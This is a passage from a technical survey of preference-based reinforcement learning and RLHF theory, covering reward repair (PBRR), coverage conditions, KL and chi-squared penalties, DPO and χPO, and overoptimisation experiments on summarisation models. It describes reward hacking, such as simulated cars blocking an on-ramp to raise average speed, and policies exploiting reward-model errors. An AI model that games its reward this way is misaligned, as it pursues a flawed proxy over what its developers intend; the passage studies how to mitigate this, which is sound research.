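Developers may instead write a reward by hand and then learn a correction to it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes an algorithm for this, PBRR, which repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward, compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and updates the correction. The comparisons therefore concern behaviour the policy has just learned, including any way it exploits errors in the reward.

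Suppose the robot's handwritten reward is 1 per fast step and ignores spills. The optimised policy takes four fast steps and spills once, while the reference takes two fast steps without a spill. The handwritten returns are 4 and 2, but the true returns are 1 and 2, so most people prefer the reference. A correction could raise the reference trajectory's return or lower the other's. When the handwritten reward ranks a pair wrongly, PBRR adds a penalty for changing the return of the preferred trajectory. Changing the reward for fast steps would incur this penalty, so the correction lowers the reward for spilling instead. When the handwritten reward ranks a pair correctly, a second penalty discourages changes to either return. PBRR reduces both penalties over time, in case the handwritten reward has other kinds of error.

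The team tested PBRR in four simulated environments where optimising the handwritten reward leads to bad behaviour. In one, the reward is the average speed of traffic, and the trained cars block a motorway on-ramp, which stops other cars from merging and slowing them down. The other three environments involve pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a grid. The team simulated the preference labels by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the true reward, and averaged each result over three runs.

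After two updates, PBRR beat every other method in every environment except traffic, where it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative and exceeded its own reference policy in all four environments. Replacing its training objective with the standard likelihood made it less stable and lowered its returns. But in the insulin task, training much longer on the repaired reward made the policy worse, so the repair had not removed every exploitable error.

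The regret theorem covers a different version, which switches to the most uncertain pair of policies, as in Dueling RL, whenever the reference comparison is much less informative. Its regret is at most a constant multiple of Dueling RL's. For the tested version, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes that people give noiseless answers about every pair of trajectories the two policies can produce, and that they judge a trajectory by how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones.

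### What better questions cannot fix

A selection method can only choose among trajectories that somebody can produce. Wang and colleagues require every compared trajectory to come from the real environment, because people may be unable to judge artificial ones, such as random pixels. Simulation relaxes this limit, but if the transition model is poor, a doctor may have to judge a course of illness that no patient could have. Even a sound judgment of that case may not help to choose a treatment.

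People must also be able to judge the pairs. Each trajectory in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, and the researchers used simulated answers partly because expert labels would have cost too much. If people guess at random on a difficult pair, their answers split evenly and the Bradley-Terry fit estimates that the returns are equal, and collecting more answers makes this wrong estimate look more certain.

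Choosing pairs well also cannot make up for an unknown relation between returns and answers. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify, even with only two candidate relations. The earlier example had three trajectories with returns 0, 1 and 3. Returns of 0, 1 and 2.2 would produce the same answers under a different increasing curve. A policy that reaches the highest trajectory 40% of the time and the lowest otherwise earns 1.2 on average with the first set of returns and 0.88 with the second, while always taking the middle trajectory earns 1 with either. More comparisons of these trajectories therefore cannot show which policy is better.

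Preferences can also form a cycle, where people prefer the first trajectory to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No reward function fits such preferences, so Wang and colleagues look for a *von Neumann winner* instead of a best policy. This is a possibly random policy whose trajectories people prefer at least half the time against any other policy. If preferences depend only on the final state, two copies of a learning algorithm competing against each other can find an approximate winner with on the order of S²AH³/ε² comparisons.

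## Language models kept close to a reference model

In the simplest theoretical account of language model training, people compare pairs of responses sampled from a reference model, which has already learned to follow instructions. Zhu and colleagues suggested that a penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the trained policy within the coverage of these comparisons. That depends on how strong the penalty is and how it measures distance.

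### Tokens as steps

Suppose a response has three tokens, each A or B, and the reference model picks each token by a fair coin flip. The policy always outputs AAA.

| Step | Ratio if the state is only the position | Ratio if the state is the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Whole response | 8 | 8 |

The last column applies to language models. To take the third step of AAA, a model must already have written AA, which the reference does a quarter of the time. The per-step coefficient is therefore 8, the same as the whole-trajectory coefficient, so the change-of-measure lemma doesn't help here. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the entire response as a single action, as do most analyses of language models.

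### The penalty and the policy it produces

Write x for a prompt, y for a response and π_ref for the reference. The penalised value of a policy is

J_β(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the two models are identical and infinite if the policy writes something the reference never would.

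To find the best policy, define

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting the result into the penalised value gives

J_β(π) = β · E[log Z(x)] − β · KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only for π = π_β, so π_β is the best policy.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z(x) is at least 1, and π_β is at most exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference to write any response. With R = 1, this limit is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. The same limit holds for a fitted reward if that reward also stays between 0 and R, so the penalty guarantees some coverage whatever errors the fitted reward has within that range.

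Lowering β weakens this guarantee quickly, but a high β reduces reward. The average reward of π_β is at most β · KL(π‖π_ref) below that of any policy π. If π always gives a response that the reference writes 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. To guarantee an average reward within 0.1 of this policy's, β must be about 0.022, which makes exp(R/β) about 10²⁰.

### A fitted reward or direct preference optimisation

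Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. As Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, explain, the formula for π_β expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels from the Bradley-Terry probability. DPO substitutes the rest of the formula into the likelihood and fits the policy directly to the recorded comparisons, so it needs no new responses during training.

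Song and colleagues compare this method with fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy on new responses that it generates. They use "global coverage" to mean all-policy coverage of whole responses. Local coverage requires a bounded density ratio to the reference only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is below a threshold.

DPO provably needs global coverage. Suppose the reference writes y₁ and y₂ with probability 1/2 each and never writes y₃, and that y₁ and y₂ are equally good. The DPO likelihood depends only on the ratio of the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, so it is the same for the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), although the second policy has an infinite divergence from the reference. The proof moves less probability to y₃, which keeps the implied rewards of y₁ and y₂ nearly exact, but the penalised value is still minus infinity.

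With a fitted reward, the optimiser computes the penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty includes y₃ whenever the policy writes it. This protects against errors in the reward, but halving β can remove the protection. Suppose the reference writes y₃ with probability one in a million, and the fitted reward wrongly gives y₃ 1 and every other response 0. The optimised policy then writes y₃ 2.2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

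Song and colleagues show that if the fitted reward has size at most R′, the optimised policy's divergence from the reference model is at most 2R′/β. The policy's penalised loss is at most on the order of C · √ε_r, where C is the local coverage constant at that divergence and ε_r is the mean squared error of the fitted reward on the reference model's responses. Bounding the error separately for the learned policy and the best policy would replace C with 2√C.

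Local coverage is a weaker requirement than global coverage, but it can still be very demanding. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response probability 0.1, the whole response has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy can produce that response 8.8% of the time with a divergence from the reference of about 20, which is 2R′/β for R′ = 1 and β = 0.1. The local constant is then at least 10⁹⁸, compared with at least 10¹⁰⁰ for the global constant. Song and colleagues warn that a bounded divergence allows exponentially large probability ratios. For π_β, the formula gives a much tighter limit on the ratio of its probabilities to the reference's, exp(2R′/β), or about 490 million here.

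Jia and colleagues prove a guarantee for DPO that uses per-step coverage (Theorem 5). They assume that transitions are deterministic, that the policy class Π contains the best penalised policy, and that the trajectory log-ratio between any policy in Π and the reference is at most V_max/β in absolute value. Their bound on the penalised loss has the same form as their bound for fitted rewards, but C is now the largest per-step coverage coefficient of any policy in Π. The amount of data required therefore grows as H³C again.

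When V_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the last assumption already limits the whole-trajectory coefficient to 22,000. For a robot that takes ten steps and has a per-step coefficient of 2, H³C is 2,000, so per-step coverage reduces the required data by a factor of about 11, ignoring constants. For a language model, the factor H³ only makes the bound worse.

Keeping the reward model separate can also help protect users' privacy. Cho and Sun add noise only when fitting the reward, and prove that this adds a separate term to the usual statistical error.

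### How far trained models move

Song and colleagues also tested a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the policy's own new responses, which need no human labels. They trained language models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. The last column below uses the measured KL divergence to bound the average density ratio under a policy, which is at least exp(KL) because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average.

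| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference | Average density ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.4 billion, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 2.8 billion, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| 2.8 billion, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 | 2 × 10²¹ |

HyPO stayed closer to the reference and won more often, as the theory predicts. But even the policy with the smallest divergence is far outside the range in which density ratios give a useful guarantee. Limiting its reward error to 0.1 would require a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁴ on the reference's responses, which no realistic number of comparisons could achieve. These policies still write reasonable summaries, so closeness in KL divergence can't fully explain why training works.

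### Coverage through features

Shared features offer a better explanation. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1). Suppose people compare only the first two, and the second is better by 1. The comparisons cover the third response's direction in feature space, as they did for the uncompared action a₄ in the four-action bandit, so a linear model correctly predicts that the third response is better than the second by another 1.

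If the reference model produces each of the three responses a third of the time and β = 1, the optimised policy has probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the data have become less likely, including the one people preferred. Researchers have often seen this in DPO training and found it puzzling. Here the drop is correct, because the policy has moved towards a better response outside the data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example where a mistaken reward causes the same pattern. So a fall in the preferred response's probability doesn't show by itself whether training is going wrong.

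Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, base their guarantee on features instead of density ratios. They assume that the part of any feature vector outside the directions covered by the training data shrinks as the number of training prompts, n, grows. Under this assumption, the loss of the policy that is optimal on the training prompts falls as 1/√n. Stopping gradient ascent after T steps adds a term of order T^{−1/4} to the loss, or T^{−1/8} if the ascent is stochastic.

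This result concerns only the second stage of training. The learner receives true rewards, and n is the number of prompts, not human comparisons. If the features vary enough in every direction, a finite number of prompts is enough to recover the true weights exactly, because the same weights give the best policy for every prompt. If the reward were fitted to human answers instead, the error from those answers would add to the error here.

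### A penalty that measures coverage

When the comparisons don't cover the relevant features, the penalty has to prevent the policy from exploiting reward errors. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the KL penalty is too weak for this and proposes one based on the chi-squared divergence, which is equivalent to penalising

C(π) = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

the average density ratio under the policy.

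Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences on the reference's responses. Up to a constant, the fitted reward can overestimate a policy's lead over the reference by √C(π) · ε. The KL divergence is at most log C(π), which grows much more slowly than √C(π). With ε = 0.01, a penalty weight of β = 0.05 and C(π) = 10,000, the overestimate can be 1, while the KL penalty is at most 0.46 and the chi-squared penalty is 500. Under the chi-squared penalty, a policy can't gain more than ε²/(4β) by exploiting errors, because √C · ε − βC never exceeds that value. But the penalty also biases the objective against a good policy π by about β · C(π).

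The resulting algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the policy's density ratio to the reference. The best policy under the new penalty has much smaller ratios. Some response must have a ratio of at most 1, and z + log z can differ between two responses by at most R/β, so the largest ratio satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β. For R = 1, this gives the following limits.

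| β | Largest ratio with the KL penalty | Largest ratio with the χPO penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 8.8 |
| 0.05 | 490 million | 18 |

The paper illustrates the difference with a safe response, which has reward 1/2, and two rare ones. The good rare response has reward 1, and the bad one has reward 0, like all other responses. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the reference model writes the safe response half the time and each rare one with probability 1/2,000. With probability 0.135, no comparison includes either rare response, and the fitted reward model may then give the reward of 1 to the bad one. If it does, the KL-penalised policy with β = 0.05 writes the bad response 96% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.48 lower than if it always gave the safe response. The χPO policy writes the bad response 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003. Even with the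 best β for this case, about 0.145, the KL-penalised policy loses 0.03.

Here the reward class is bounded, and DPO is equivalent to fitting a reward and optimising it with a KL penalty. The loss would therefore be the same with online optimisation, so computing the penalty on new responses does not solve the whole problem.

Theorem 3.1 bounds the policy error of χPO against any target policy by order

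V · e^{2R} · √( C(π_tar) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

where V limits the reward differences implied by the policies in Π. This is single-policy coverage without a confidence set. The best β depends on C(π_tar), which developers don't know. A fixed choice that works for all targets replaces √C(π_tar) with C(π_tar). The exponential dependence on the reward range remains.

The guarantee also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can form cycles and the goal is a von Neumann winner, the paper proves that covering one winner is not enough. Even with two candidate preference models, there is a problem on which every learner has an expected error of at least 1/8 for every n.

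### Overoptimisation in experiments

Overoptimisation means that a policy's true quality falls while its score under the reward model keeps rising. Researchers had documented it by 2022. The χPO experiments show how it depends on the penalty and the length of training. The team trained a one-billion-parameter model on the same summarisation task, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three runs.

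| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between the methods is within the noise. DPO gets worse with every further pass, and its performance collapses with the weaker penalty. χPO is much less sensitive to these changes, but it also loses 8.5 points between one and four passes at β = 0.05, so the stronger penalty doesn't prevent all deterioration. The same β also constrains χPO more strongly than DPO, which explains part of the gap at low β.

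Neither this experiment nor that of Song and colleagues measured how a reward model's error grows as the policy moves away from the reference, though the latter's results offer one hint. Their reward model gave almost the same score to the 2.8-billion-parameter DPO and HyPO policies (2.43 and 2.51), while HyPO came out six points ahead in GPT-4's judgments. The DPO policy was also much further from the reference, so the reward model may have overrated it. But DPO was not optimising that reward model, and GPT-4's judgments also contain errors. In a direct test, people would compare each policy's own responses at increasing divergences from the reference, and researchers would check the reward model's predictions against their answers.

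### Faster rates when the penalty is part of the goal

The earlier formula for J_β implies that a policy's penalised loss is exactly β · KL(π̂‖π_β). If π̂ is the best policy for a fitted reward with small errors, the loss is about the variance of those errors divided by 2β. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01 and β = 0.1, the loss is about 0.0005. Because the loss depends on the square of the errors, halving them cuts it to a quarter, and it can fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

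Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove such a rate for comparisons, using two rounds of data collection. People first compare m pairs of responses from the reference, and developers fit a reward and compute the corresponding policy. People then compare n pairs of that policy's responses, and the developers refit the reward to all the data. A penalised loss of order ε requires numbers of order

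m = D²/β² and n = 1/(βε),

each multiplied by e^B, where B is the largest reward, and by the logarithm of the size of the reward class. D² is a coverage coefficient based on the reward class. It compares the largest squared error on any response with the error variance under the reference, after removing any constant for each prompt. For linear rewards with d features, a well-chosen reference makes D² of order d.

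The first round makes the fitted reward accurate to within β on every response. The policies that matter in the rest of the proof are then at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely as the intermediate policy to write any given response, so the second round has good coverage. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 10,000 comparisons for the first round and 1,000 for the second, before the common factors. A bound of D²/ε² would give a million.

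Under local coverage, Zhao and colleagues need on the order of C/(βε) comparisons, compared with C²/ε² in the bound of Song and colleagues. They also prove a lower bound of order min(1/(βε), 1/ε²), leaving out the dependence on the size of the reward class. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε holds only if β stays fixed as ε shrinks. To come within ε of the best unpenalised reward, developers may have to lower β in proportion to ε, which makes 1/(βε) grow as 1/ε² again.

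Later papers reduce the coverage requirement for fixed data. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) achieves the 1/ε rate with single-policy coverage by adding pessimism, and extends its analysis to comparisons. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine how strong the penalty must be when the data are noisy scores. For S prompts, A responses per prompt and single-policy coefficient C, the best possible penalised loss is of order

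min( SAC/(βn), √(SAC/n) ),

up to logarithms. With SAC = 1,000 and n = 100,000, the two terms are equal at β = 0.1. A penalty of β = 0.5 reduces the loss from about 0.1 to 0.02, while values of β below 0.1 bring no benefit. Their algorithm subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each response's average score before applying the formula for π_β. For comparisons without pessimism, the best bound they list contains a factor of exp(1/β), the same exponential as in the density ratio.

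*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) studies the same question for tasks with many steps. Earlier proofs don't cover the way Q-learning updates its value estimates in these tasks.

### Better policies as sources of data

The penalty also links a policy's value to its coverage of the best policy. Without a penalty, two deterministic policies can have almost equal values and no response in common. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, prove that this can't happen with a penalty if the log density ratios to the reference are at most R/β in size. If a policy's penalised value is g below the best, the average density ratio of the best policy to it is at most

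1 + K · g/β,

where K is close to exp(2R/β). With R = 1, β = 0.5 and g = 0.01, this is about 2.2, so the policy's responses are good data for learning the best policy. With β = 0.1 it is about 49 million, and the result has little practical value.

Huang and colleagues use this to learn from existing reward models that only partly match human preferences, such as one trained for another language. Their algorithm trains a policy on each of these models and collects data with whichever policy has the highest estimated value. It also trains a policy offline on all the data collected so far and adds it to the candidates. As learning proceeds, the data cover the best policy increasingly well, and the loss of the offline policy falls as 1/√T after T comparisons, without a factor for the number of possible responses.

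How soon this rate begins depends strongly on β. The average value gap of the data-collecting policies must first fall to about β/K, which is 0.009 for β = 0.5 and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for β = 0.1. If the gap falls as 1/√T, this takes about 13,000 comparisons for β = 0.5 and 2 × 10¹⁹ for β = 0.1, ignoring other factors. In practice, Huang and colleagues choose between sources by their win rates against the current policy, which are easier to estimate than values. They report that this version worked well in summarisation experiments with T5, a small language model.
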